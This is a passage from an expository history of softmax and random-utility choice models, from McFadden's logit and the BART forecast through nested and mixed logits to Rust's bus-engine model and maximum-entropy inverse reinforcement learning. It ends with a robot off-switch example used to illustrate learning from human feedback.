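The noise starts to matter when someone applies scores fitted to pairs to another kind of choice. Predicting which of eight answers a user will pick means using the softmax over eight options, and the pairs contain no evidence for that formula. Asking annotators for the worst answer instead of the best raises the same problem. Luce proved in 1959 that if people pick the highest total as best and the lowest as worst, and the two kinds of choice agree on pairs, no noise distribution lets both follow his axiom unless all the options are equally good. Yellott's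 work shows that this happens because looking for the lowest total turns Gumbel noise into its mirror image. In the running example, people with Gumbel noise name the worst option as worst 70% of the time, whereas the softmax with its utilities reversed predicts 67%.

The discrepancies in these examples are a few percentage points, and other errors in human feedback may well be larger. But measuring the discrepancies in real data would require asking annotators to choose from at least three answers at a time.

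## 1965–2000: Economists fit the model to real choices and meet its limits

Luce's rule gives scale values only to options that people have already had the chance to choose. A planner deciding whether to build a railway needs to know how many people would ride a line that doesn't exist yet. Daniel McFadden addressed this problem by describing each option by its features, such as cost and travel time, and estimating how much weight people give to each feature. If people weigh features the same way when a new line opens, the planner can calculate its utility from its fares and timetable.

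In 1965, McFadden wrote a program to fit such a model, prompted by Phoebe Cottingham's work on highway route selection. He learned soon afterwards that John Cragg and Henri Theil were developing similar methods. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded him a share of the 2000 economics prize for this work, citing his "theory and methods for analyzing discrete choice" in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2000*.

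### Fitting the weights

Write x_j for the list of numbers that describes option j, and θ for the list of weights. The utility of option j is the weighted sum u_j = θ·x_j. With β fixed at 1, the choice probabilities are

P_j = exp(θ·x_j) / Σ_k exp(θ·x_k).

If a person picks option i, the logarithm of that choice's probability is

ℓ(θ) = θ·x_i − ln Σ_k exp(θ·x_k).

Each person in a survey adds one such term to the log-likelihood, and the options and their features can differ from person to person. This matters for commuters, who use different bus stops and walk different distances to reach them.

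To find the best θ, differentiate. The first term gives x_i. The second gives Σ_k x_k exp(θ·x_k) divided by Σ_k exp(θ·x_k), which is the average of the features weighted by the choice probabilities. The gradient is therefore

∇ℓ(θ) = x_i − Σ_k P_k x_k,

the features of the chosen option minus their expected value under the model.

If three options have a single feature equal to 2, 1 and 0, and θ starts at 1, the utilities are the same as in the running example. The probabilities are therefore 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the expected feature is 2 × 0.665 + 0.245 = 1.575. If the person picks the middle option, the gradient is 1 − 1.575 = −0.575. The person chose less of the feature than the current weight implies, so the weight should fall. Moving θ by a tenth of the gradient takes it to about 0.94.

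The second derivative shows whether such steps lead to the best answer. Raising θ shifts probability toward options with more of the feature than average: the derivative of P_k is P_k(x_k − x̄), where x̄ is the expected feature vector. Differentiating the gradient therefore gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

H = −Σ_k P_k (x_k − x̄)(x_k − x̄)ᵀ.

This is minus the covariance matrix of the features under the choice probabilities. Along any direction v, the curvature is minus the variance of v·x. A variance cannot be negative, so the log-likelihood never curves upward, and any local maximum is also a global one. It is flat only in directions in which the options never differ. A commuter's income, for instance, is the same whichever way she travels, so it drops out of the model unless the analyst lets its effect differ between options.

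In the example the variance is 0.424. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the variance, moves θ from 1 to −0.355, then to 0.015, and then to zero to three decimal places. Zero is correct for this one observation because at θ = 0 all three options are equally likely and the expected feature is 1, the same as the feature of the option the person chose.

McFadden pointed out that the Hessian does not depend on which options people actually chose, which helps in writing efficient programs. Joseph Berkson's older method used observed choice frequencies in a weighted linear regression. It is quick, but it needs many choices made under identical conditions, and with more than three or four explanatory variables it is often impossible to group real data that way. Maximum likelihood can use a single choice from each person. The proof of concavity requires utility to be linear in θ, and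 even then the maximum may lie at infinity, as it did for the unbeaten chess player.

The way an analyst samples people also affects the estimates. Surveying commuters on a bus is cheap, but it selects them by the choice the model is meant to explain. Maximising the ordinary likelihood then generally gives estimates that stay wrong however large the sample. Charles Manski and Steven Lerman showed how to correct this by reweighting the observations.

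There is no comparable shortcut for normal noise. If the noise terms are normal and may be correlated, the model is the multinomial probit, and with J options each choice probability is an integral over J − 1 dimensions. A computer has to evaluate this integral for every person at every step of the search. In 1976 McFadden judged the computation simple for three options, demanding for four or five, and impractical for more.

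### Forecasting a railway

At the maximum, the gradient is zero, so the features of the chosen options, summed over the sample, equal their expected values under the model. If one feature is a dummy variable that equals 1 for driving alone and 0 for every other option, the fitted share of solo drivers exactly equals the observed share, even if the model is poor. Testing the model therefore requires choices that were not used to fit it.

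McFadden's team tested the model on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway then under construction around San Francisco. They surveyed travellers in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973 and interviewed the same people again in 1975, once trains were running. Planners at the time relied on gravity models, which treat travel between two zones as proportional to the zones' sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. These models are of little use for predicting demand for an entirely new way of travelling. McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that the official forecast gave BART about 15% of work trips, based loosely on gravity calculations "with a dollop of BART boosterism". His team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

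He added that they were to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would take the bus once BART was open.

The details in Train (1977), *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, are less favorable than the headline result. Train fitted a logit model to the choices of 771 workers surveyed before BART opened, who could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to a bus. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to their actual choices was 0.46, compared with 0.25 for a uniform guess among the four options.

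Dividing one weight by another cancels the arbitrary unit of utility, so the ratio of the weight on walking time to the weight on cost is the rate at which a worker would pay to reduce walking time. That rate was 243% of the worker's wage, compared with 91% for time on board a bus and 227% for time in a car. The car figure was higher than Train expected. He thought this was because driving in rush-hour traffic is more tiresome than sitting on a bus.

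For the forecast, Train calculated BART's costs and travel times. He had no estimates of how its unmeasured qualities would affect people, so he assumed that walking to BART was like walking to a bus and driving to BART was like driving to a bus. The table compares his predictions with what a sample of workers did after BART opened. In the two right-hand columns, he removed the option of walking to BART and the people who chose it.

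| Way to work | Predicted, % | Actual, % | Predicted without walking to BART, % | Actual without walking to BART, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Share a car | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Walk to bus | 11.4 | 10.7 | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| Drive to bus | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Walk to BART | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Bus to BART | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Drive to BART | 3.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
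| **All BART** | **12.3** | **6.8** | **6.3** | **6.2** |

The full model predicted a BART share of 12.3%, which is closer to the official forecast of 15% than to the outcome. McFadden's figures of 6.3% and 6.2% appear only in the right-hand columns. If that is where they come from, the close match was not a true forecast, because nobody could have known before the railway opened to leave out the option of walking to BART. The shares also imply that the reduced sample contained 631 workers, of whom 39 took BART. The sampling error on the actual share is about one percentage point, so agreement to a tenth of a point is partly luck.

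Train tentatively attributed the errors mainly to how the options were described. When he refitted the model to the later sample, walking to BART had an unexplained disadvantage compared with walking to a bus. He had wondered whether people disliked crossing the car parks around the stations, but he found no significant difference in how they valued a minute's walk to BART and a minute's walk to a bus. The walking times were also suspect. His team had derived the 1975 bus network from a plan for 1980 by removing the lines that did not yet exist, but had not lengthened the walks to match. In the data, average walks to the bus were 1.78 times as long before BART as after, although the bus system had hardly changed. If Train was right, replacing the softmax with another choice rule would not have corrected the forecast.

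### A pony and two bicycles

Train fitted a model to choices among four options and used it to predict choices among seven. This prediction relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that adding options doesn't change the odds among the existing ones.

IIA also lets researchers fit the model without data on every option. A family looking for a home may have thousands of dwellings to choose from, too many for a researcher to describe. McFadden showed in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* that a researcher can keep the dwelling the family chose, add a few others drawn at random, and fit the logit as if these were the only ones available. The estimates still converge on the right weights because, under IIA, the odds among the sampled dwellings are the same as in the full set.

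Luce's model has trouble with options that resemble each other. Gerard Debreu raised this problem in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using the example of a choice among a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) call his example the best-known violation of Luce's model and retell it with a train, a yellow bus and a red bus.

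In McFadden's version, people choose between a pony and a bicycle, picking each half the time. If they are then offered a second bicycle that differs from the first only in colour and trim, those who wanted a pony still want one, and the others divide themselves between the bicycles. The sensible shares are therefore 1/2 for the pony and 1/4 for each bicycle. But in the logit model, the original even split means that the pony and the first bicycle have equal utility, and the second bicycle has the same utility as the first, so the softmax gives each option 1/3. With nine bicycles, the pony's predicted share would fall to 1/10.

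Adjusting the utilities does not solve this problem, because the choices between pairs have already fixed them. Nor does changing the distribution of the noise. If the three utilities are equal and the noise terms are independent draws from the same distribution, each option must have a probability of one third. McFadden concluded more generally, from work by Amos Tversky, that any model has this defect if its probabilities depend only on average utilities and make no allowance for similarity between options.

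The logit fails here because it assumes that the noise in each option's utility is independent. A person who prefers a bicycle to a pony probably likes machines or has nowhere to keep an animal, and either reason applies equally to both bicycles. But the logit draws new noise for the second bicycle, which gives it another chance to beat the pony. Planners who use the model will therefore systematically overestimate demand for new options. In *Nested logit models*, Bierlaire considers a car and a bus with equal travel times. If half the bus passengers ride red buses and half ride blue ones, and the analyst enters the two colours as separate options, the predicted share of car travel falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the travel times are unchanged.

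### Checking whether IIA holds

Analysts knew that IIA could fail long before they routinely tested for it. In *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, McFadden and Hausman (1984) observed that IIA had remained "basically a maintained assumption in applications" and proposed tests that were easy to compute.

Their best-known test uses a property of Luce's axiom. If IIA holds, the weights that explain choices from the full set also explain choices from any part of it. So fit the logit to all the data and call the estimate θ_full. Then delete an option, together with everyone who chose it, and fit the model again to get θ_part. Under IIA, both estimates aim at the same θ and differ only by sampling error. If IIA fails, they will usually drift apart. The statistic is

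(θ_part − θ_full)ᵀ (V_part − V_full)⁻¹ (θ_part − θ_full),

where V_part and V_full are the estimated covariance matrices of the two estimates. The variance of the difference equals the difference of the variances because the full-data estimate is the most precise one available when the model is right. In large samples, if IIA holds, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution.

Suppose the model has a single weight. Its estimate is 1.00 (standard error 0.10) from the full data and 1.30 (standard error 0.18) after the deletion. The statistic is 0.30² / (0.18² − 0.10²) = 4.0, just above 3.84, the value it would exceed by chance one time in twenty if IIA held. The analyst would therefore reject IIA at the 5% level.

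A rejection does not identify the cause, which might be similar options, tastes that vary between people, or a missing feature. Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the analyst chooses which option to delete and may choose the wrong one. The test also requires choice sets with at least three options, so it cannot be used on data made up entirely of pairs.

### Sorting options into nests

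The cheapest repair puts similar options into groups, or nests, and lets their disturbances be correlated. Let ρ measure the similarity within a nest, from 0 for unrelated disturbances up to a limit of 1 for identical ones. With the two bicycles in a nest and the pony outside it, the nested logit gives

P(pony) = exp(u_p) / ( exp(u_p) + [exp(u_1/(1−ρ)) + exp(u_2/(1−ρ))]^(1−ρ) ),

where u_p is the utility of the pony and u_1 and u_2 are those of the bicycles. When all three are equal, this simplifies to 1 / (1 + 2^(1−ρ)). At ρ = 0 the pony gets a third, as in the ordinary logit. At ρ = 0.5 its share is 41%, at ρ = 0.9 it is 48%, and as ρ approaches 1 it approaches a half. If only one bicycle is on offer, the pony's share is a half whatever ρ is, so the model can now match both the pair and the triple.

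One can read the formula as a choice in two stages. Within the nest, the person picks a bicycle by a softmax in which every utility is divided by 1 − ρ, so a difference between similar things counts for more. At ρ = 0.5, the person picks a bicycle that is better by one unit 88% of the time instead of 73%. In the other stage, the person chooses between the nest and the pony. The nest's utility is (1 − ρ) times the log-sum-exp of the scaled utilities inside it, a quantity economists call the inclusive value. As in the ordinary logit, the log-sum-exp measures how good the best of a set is likely to be.

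The nested logit belongs to a larger family. McFadden showed that an analyst can write down a function G of the exponentiated utilities y_j = exp(u_j) and obtain a choice model with the probabilities

P_i = y_i · (∂G/∂y_i) / G.

G must be non-negative, must double when every y_j doubles, and must grow without limit as any single y_j does. Its mixed derivatives must also alternate in sign, which ensures that the formula comes from a valid noise distribution. He called these generalized extreme value models. Each option's noise is still Gumbel on its own, but the noise terms need not be independent. Setting G to the plain sum of the y_j gives the softmax. For the pony and the bicycles, G is the denominator of the nested formula. The family also allows an option to belong to more than one nest.

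All of these probabilities have closed forms, so they are quick to compute. But when the analyst fits all the parameters at once, the likelihood is no longer guaranteed to have a single peak. The analyst can instead fit the choices within nests first, as an ordinary logit, and then the choice between nests, but this gives less precise estimates. The larger problem is that someone has to decide which options are similar enough to share a nest. McFadden's own example groups dwellings by community, whereas John Quigley, studying Pittsburgh, reversed the order and put housing type at the top of the tree, and neither is obviously wrong. IIA also still holds within each nest, so the problem of near-duplicates returns if the analyst draws the nests too broadly.

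Grouping similar options removed only part of the error in Train's BART predictions. Train suspected that the five kinds of public transport in his model were too similar for IIA to hold, which would have inflated their combined share. The ordinary logit predicted 37% too many users of public transport. A model that grouped the five together and computed their joint appeal with a log-sum-exp still predicted 22% too many. A variant that used only each person's most likely form of public transport predicted 35% too many. He concluded that the failure of IIA might have contributed to the error but was not the main cause.

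### Letting the noise be correlated

The probit deals with similarity more directly, because its normally distributed errors can have any correlations. Hausman and Wise (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a way to estimate a probit that doesn't assume it and allows correlation among the options.

Variation in taste is a natural source of correlation. Suppose people differ in how much they like machines. This taste raises or lowers the utility of both bicycles together and does not affect the pony's. Each option also has a small independent disturbance. If the variance of the taste is nine times that of each small disturbance, and the three options are equally good on average, the pony's share is 43%. As the taste's relative variance grows, the share approaches a half. Options with similar features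 automatically receive similar disturbances, so the analyst does not have to define nests.

The integral has an exact solution for three equally good options, which gives the 43%, but in general it has none, and the computing problem returns. Estimating unrestricted correlations also requires a lot of data. With seven options, as in the BART study, the analyst would have to estimate 20 variances and correlations even after fixing the scale, and most surveys provide little information about many of them. Deriving the correlations from a few varying tastes reduces that number, but the analyst then has to choose which tastes vary.

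### Mixing logits

The mixed logit keeps the softmax for each person and lets the weights θ differ between people. If g(θ) is the density of weights in the population, the share choosing option i is

P_i = ∫ [ exp(θ·x_i) / Σ_k exp(θ·x_k) ] g(θ) dθ.

IIA then holds for each individual but not for the population. Suppose half of all people value a pony 3 units above a bicycle and the other half value it 3 units below. With one bicycle, the pony's share is 50%. With two identical bicycles, pony lovers choose the pony 91% of the time and bicycle lovers choose it 2% of the time, for an average of 47%. If the gap is 5 units, the average is 49.5%, because most people have firm preferences and a second bicycle changes few decisions.

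McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that under mild conditions a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. Their proof replaces the true utility with a polynomial in the features whose coefficients are random, then adds independent Gumbel noise small enough that it seldom changes which option is best. Once the coefficients are fixed, only the Gumbel noise is random, so the choice probabilities are a softmax. The Gumbel distribution is used for mathematical convenience and implies almost nothing about how people choose.

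The theorem guarantees that a good approximation exists but does not show how to find it. It gives no rule for choosing the distribution g or the number of polynomial terms, and the data may not be sufficient to determine the parameters. Analysts commonly use a few features with normally distributed weights, and the theorem does not guarantee that such a model is close to the truth.

The integral rarely has a closed form either, so researchers usually approximate it by drawing many values of θ at random, computing the softmax for each and averaging the results. The average is an unbiased estimate of the probability, but its logarithm is a biased estimate of the log-probability, and the log-likelihood is a sum of these logarithms. For the bias to become negligible, the number of draws per person must grow faster than the square root of the survey's size. The log-likelihood also loses the concavity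 it has in the ordinary logit.

McFadden and Train applied the method to a survey in which 4,654 people each chose among six hypothetical vehicles that ran on petrol, methanol, natural gas or electricity. Letting six of the weights vary raised the log-likelihood from −7,391.8 to −7,358.9, far more than chance would explain. But the typical predicted probability of the choices people made rose only from 0.204 to 0.206, so the mixed model was hardly better at predicting individual answers.

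The estimates of people's tastes changed much more. In the ordinary logit, the baseline group of respondents had a mild distaste for electric vehicles, with a weight of −0.18. In the mixed logit, the average weight was −1.57 with a standard deviation of 3.38, which implies that about a third of that group would prefer an electric vehicle to an otherwise identical one. The two models would give a manufacturer quite different predictions about which cars a new electric model would displace. The weight on price also nearly doubled, from −0.185 to −0.362. Because the Gumbel noise sets the unit of utility, the larger weight means that respondents' choices look more consistent, as one would expect if much of what the ordinary logit treated as noise was really differences in taste.

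It is hard to judge from the ordinary logit whether a dataset needs this treatment. Hahn, Hausman and Lustig (2020), in *Specification test on mixed logit models*, extended the deletion test to models that already include mixing. McFadden and Train offered a quicker check that starts from the ordinary logit. For each feature whose weight might vary, the analyst adds a new feature equal to half the squared distance between an option's value and the expected value under the fitted model, then tests whether it improves the fit. The idea is that if some people are strongly drawn to an option with extreme features, it attracts more people than the average taste would suggest.

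McFadden and Train tried the check on simulated datasets, each with 1,000 choices among three options. In one experiment, half the population cared only about one feature and the other half only about another. The check detected this variation 40% of the time at the 5% significance level. In another, a single feature had a weight of 1.5 for half the people and −0.5 for the rest, so the two halves disagreed about whether it was good or bad. The check detected this variation only 8% of the time, barely above the 5% rate expected from false alarms. McFadden and Train noted that such a pattern of tastes is difficult to distinguish from additional Gumbel noise.

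## From 1987: Inferring goals from behaviour

For McFadden's commuters, taking the bus on Monday did not change the options on Tuesday. But someone who puts off repairing a machine saves money this month and has an older machine next month, so the decision reflects a forecast as well as an immediate cost. To infer what such a person values, an observer needs a model of how people plan as well as how they choose.

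### When to replace a bus engine

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, built such a model of the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep the engine in each bus or replace it with a rebuilt one. He replaced engines at anywhere between 82,400 and 387,300 miles, although the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage if mileage were all that mattered.

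Rust treated the noise in Zurcher's decisions as information that Zurcher had and the analyst lacked, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly, or the fact that every service bay was full. He objected to simply adding a random error to the fixed-mileage rule, because it is inconsistent to assume that Zurcher makes the best decision and then that he randomly departs from it. In Rust's model, Zurcher always picks the best action, but he has to plan for noise he hasn't seen yet.

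Write s for the state (here the mileage), a for an action, r(s, a) for its immediate reward, and δ for the discount factor, the weight on next month's value relative to this month's. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a, including its later consequences but leaving out this month's noise. Zurcher picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε_a. If the ε's are independent Gumbel draws, shifted so that their average is zero, the earlier result about the best of several Gumbel totals gives the expected value of being in state s:

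V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ_a exp(βQ(s, a)).

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the state that follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ E[V(s′)].

Together these form a Bellman equation, the standard recursive equation for planning over time, with a log-sum-exp where the ordinary version has a maximum. If three actions have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the ordinary equation values the state at 2 and this one values it at 2.41. The extra 0.41 is what the planner expects to gain from seeing the noise before choosing. The choice probabilities are the usual softmax, with Q in place of utility:

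P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)).

Economists call this a dynamic logit. To fit it, Rust guessed the costs, solved the Bellman equation for that guess, computed the likelihood of Zurcher's decisions, and adjusted the guess. The data covered 104 buses and 8,156 monthly decisions.

Choices alone cannot determine the unit of utility, but Rust used the average cost of replacing an engine in one of the newer buses, $9,499, to convert his estimates into dollars. He concluded that Zurcher behaved as if monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the engine. He also showed Zurcher several curves of replacement probability against mileage and asked which best described his behaviour. Zurcher picked those that flattened out at 7 or 8% a month after about 350,000 miles, and Rust used his answer to help choose between cost functions that fitted the data about equally well.

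The estimates depend heavily on how far ahead Zurcher is assumed to have looked. Rust's figures assume a monthly discount factor of 0.9999. If Zurcher cared only about the current month (δ = 0), the same decisions imply that monthly costs rose by about $126 per 5,000 miles, because only a very large immediate saving could justify a new engine. Rust rejected the short-sighted model partly because such a steep rise is implausible. The statistical evidence against it was weaker, with a p-value of 0.053 for the 1975 buses. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, rebuilt the dataset from the raw files, found that about ten monthly observations had been put in the wrong mileage category, and got a p-value of 0.078.

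More data of the same kind might not have settled the question. When Rust allowed running costs to be any function of mileage, the short-sighted and far-sighted versions of the model gave exactly the same fit. To infer someone's goals from their behaviour, an observer has to assume something about how they plan or already know something about their goals.

The model also assumes that the noise is drawn independently each month, given the bus's mileage. A bus with a chronic fault would violate this assumption. Rust tested it by checking whether last month's decision helped predict this month's. It did for the newer buses (p = 0.004) but not clearly for the 1975 ones (p = 0.15), and he suspected that lasting differences between buses were the cause.

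### Rewards that explain behaviour

Rust noted that operations researchers usually start from costs and work out the best maintenance policy, whereas he was solving the "inverse" problem. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed that problem in general form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning finds a policy that maximises reward, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. The setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

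Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal. For a fixed policy, the value of each state is a weighted sum of rewards, so this assumption can be written as a set of linear inequalities requiring the observed action in every state to be worth at least as much as each alternative. Too many reward functions satisfy these inequalities. For example, if every reward is zero, all behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that made the observed policy better than the alternatives by a wide margin. But if the demonstrator makes mistakes, there may be no reward function, apart from trivial ones like zero, that makes everything the person did optimal.

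A likelihood handles both problems. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated each observed action as evidence about the reward function r, with

P(a | s, r) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b)),

where Q*(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking a now and acting optimally ever after. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior probability for each candidate reward function, and normalising, gives a posterior distribution over reward functions.

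Suppose a driver can take a motorway or a coast road. If she cares about time, the motorway's Q* is 2 higher than the coast road's. If she cares about scenery, it is 1 lower. At β = 1, she takes the motorway with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. An observer who initially considers the two goals equally likely and sees her take the motorway once should assign a 77% probability to her caring about time. A second motorway trip raises this to 91%. A trip along the coast would lower it without ruling out either goal. The zero reward function becomes a less attractive explanation because it gives both roads the same probability.

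This takes a lot of computation, because Q* must be solved again for each candidate reward function. Both models use a softmax, but Rust's Zurcher plans for the noise in his future choices, whereas Ramachandran and Amir calculate Q* as if the demonstrator, who may make a mistake now, will choose optimally from then on.

### Maximum entropy over whole routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential to entire trajectories instead of single actions, to predict the routes of taxi drivers. Each route ζ has a list of features f_ζ, such as its miles of motorway and its number of left turns, and its reward is a weighted sum θ·f_ζ. Pieter Abbeel and Ng had earlier looked for behaviour whose average features matched the demonstrators' average f̃. If the reward is linear in the features, such behaviour earns as much reward as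 the demonstrators did, whatever the true weights are. But many distributions over routes have the same average features.

Suppose three routes contain 2, 1 and 0 miles of motorway and drivers average 1.575 miles. About 79% of drivers could be taking the first route, 21% the last and none the middle one, but the average gives no reason to assume that gap. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution that matches the average and has the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The derivation has four steps.

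1. Maximise the entropy subject to two constraints: Σ P(ζ) = 1 and Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃.
2. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, λ for the first and a list θ for the second, and form −Σ P ln P + λ(Σ P − 1) + θ·(Σ P f_ζ − f̃).
3. Set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero. This gives −ln P(ζ) − 1 + λ + θ·f_ζ = 0, so P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) × exp(λ − 1).
4. The second factor is the same for every route, and the probabilities must sum to one, so

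P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Σ_ζ′ exp(θ·f_ζ′).

Entropy is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. The multipliers θ are the reward weights. In the example, θ = 1 matches the average, and the probabilities are again 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Their entropy is 0.83, compared with 0.52 for the distribution with the gap.

One estimates θ by maximising the likelihood of the observed routes. The gradient is the average features of those routes minus the average expected under the model, as in McFadden's logit with routes as the options. The new computational element is a recursion, similar to Rust's, that avoids listing every route.

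The maximum-entropy derivation gives the same formula as Gumbel noise, but for a different reason. The Gumbel derivation assumes that a person adds noise of a particular shape to each option and takes the best. The maximum-entropy derivation describes an observer who knows only some averages and wants to assume nothing further, so it makes no claim about how drivers think. That makes it safer for imitation, where matching the averages is enough. It is a weaker basis for saying that θ describes what drivers value, because the result depends on which averages the observer chose to match. For example, if the observer also recorded that no drivers took the middle route, the same principle would give the distribution with the gap.

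### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map of the Pittsburgh area had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described each route. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403, predicting each route from its start and destination. One comparison model always predicted the fastest route. Another, maximum-margin planning, fitted weights to make the observed routes better than the alternatives by a margin. The action softmax weighted the options at each junction by exp(Q*), as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

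| Model | Average share of distance matched, % | Trips matched to at least 90%, % | Average log-probability of the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38 | 43.12 | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29 | 46.56 | – |
| Action softmax, most likely route | 77.30 | 50.37 | −7.91 |
| Action softmax, cheapest route under its weights | 77.74 | 50.75 | – |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.79 | 52.98 | −6.85 |

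The maximum-entropy model was significantly better on every measure, but it matched only one percentage point more of the distance than the best version of the action softmax. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route rule came from learning any weights at all. The gap in log-probability was larger, with the maximum-entropy model typically giving the driver's actual route nearly three times the probability that the action softmax did. Some of that gap may arise because Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model over a limited class of reasonably good routes instead of every possible route.

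Ziebart and colleagues used a small map to explain the difference between the two softmaxes. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. Route 3 branches off at the start, while routes 1 and 2 share a first stretch and then divide. The softmax over routes gives each route a probability of one third. The action softmax gives equal probability to the two equally good actions at the first junction, so route 3 gets a half and routes 1 and 2 get a quarter each. On the return trip the junctions come in a different order, so the action softmax gives different probabilities even though the roads are the same. They considered this a defect.

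Rust's version of the action softmax instead gives each of the three routes a probability of one third. With his log-sum-exp, the shared stretch is worth ln 2 more than route 3 because it leads to two good options, so it gets twice the probability, which its two routes split equally. Routes with the same total reward are equally likely on any map where each turn leads to a known place and there is no discounting. The probability of each step is exp(β(Q − V)), where Q is the step's reward plus the V of the next junction. Multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels every intermediate V and leaves exp(β × total reward) divided by a constant.

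It is less clear whether each route should have a probability of one third. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they pass, they are near-duplicates, like the two bicycles offered alongside the pony. In that case, the action softmax's probability of one half for route 3 looks more sensible.

### When outcomes are random

The two approaches differ more seriously when luck affects the outcome. Suppose a driver can take a ring road, with a guaranteed reward of 1, or head for a bridge that is open half the time. The bridge gives a reward of 4 if open and −4 if closed, which averages to 0, so the ring road is better. With β = 1, a softmax over actions gives the bridge a probability of 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27.

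For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that weights each trajectory by exp(reward) times the probability of the chance events in it. The ring road's weight is e = 2.7. The bridge's is ½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴ = 27.3, nearly all of it from the case where the bridge is open. The probability of heading for the bridge is therefore 0.91. This is wrong because the approximation averages the exponentials of the rewards instead of taking the exponential of the average. It treats a lucky outcome as if the driver could have chosen it, but she can't control whether the bridge is open.

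For these rewards, no positive β gives the ring road a probability above 51%. A learner that used this formula and watched a careful driver take the ring road every day would have to conclude that she disliked the bridge for some other reason. Ziebart and colleagues stated that their approximation assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. The taxi results are unaffected because their road map had no random outcomes.

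The standard correction is to maximise causal entropy, which counts only the uncertainty in the person's actions given what she has seen so far. Chance events keep their real probabilities. The solution is Rust's pair of equations, which take the log-sum-exp over actions in each possible next state and then average over those states. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this approach the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

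*Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) also returns to Rust's interpretation. It assumes that drivers always take their best route and that their choices look random only because the observer cannot see all their rewards. It then derives maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a special case. As with single choices, the same formula can describe drivers who choose partly at random and drivers who always choose the best route.

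### One formula for many kinds of feedback

People also reveal what they want by comparing two trajectories, pushing a robot's arm aside or switching it off. Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a learner can treat all of these as Boltzmann choices. It needs two things: the set C of options the person chose from, and a grounding function ψ that maps each option to robot behaviour, since a reward function can score a trajectory but not a push or a sentence. The probability that the person picks option c is

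P(c | r, C) = exp(β E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ_k exp(β E[r(ψ(k))]),

where k runs over C and the expectation matters only if an option corresponds to several possible trajectories. It sits inside the exponential, so the formula avoids the error in the bridge example.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour the option corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
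| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's trajectory, smoothly bent to follow the push |
| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | The robot stays where it is, or carries on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any trajectory that fits the instruction, with equal probability |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

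In the first example, a robot with an off switch is about to cross a rug to make a delivery worth 2. Either the person doesn't mind about the rug, or crossing it does harm worth 4. Stopping is worth 0 in both cases, and carrying on is worth 2 if the person doesn't mind and −2 if they do. At β = 1, a person who doesn't mind presses the switch with probability exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(2)) = 0.12, and a person who minds presses it with probability exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−2)) = 0.88. If the person presses the switch, a robot that began with even odds should assign probability 0.88 to the rug mattering. If nobody presses it, the robot should assign probability 0.88 to the rug not mattering, which is reasonable only if the person was watching.

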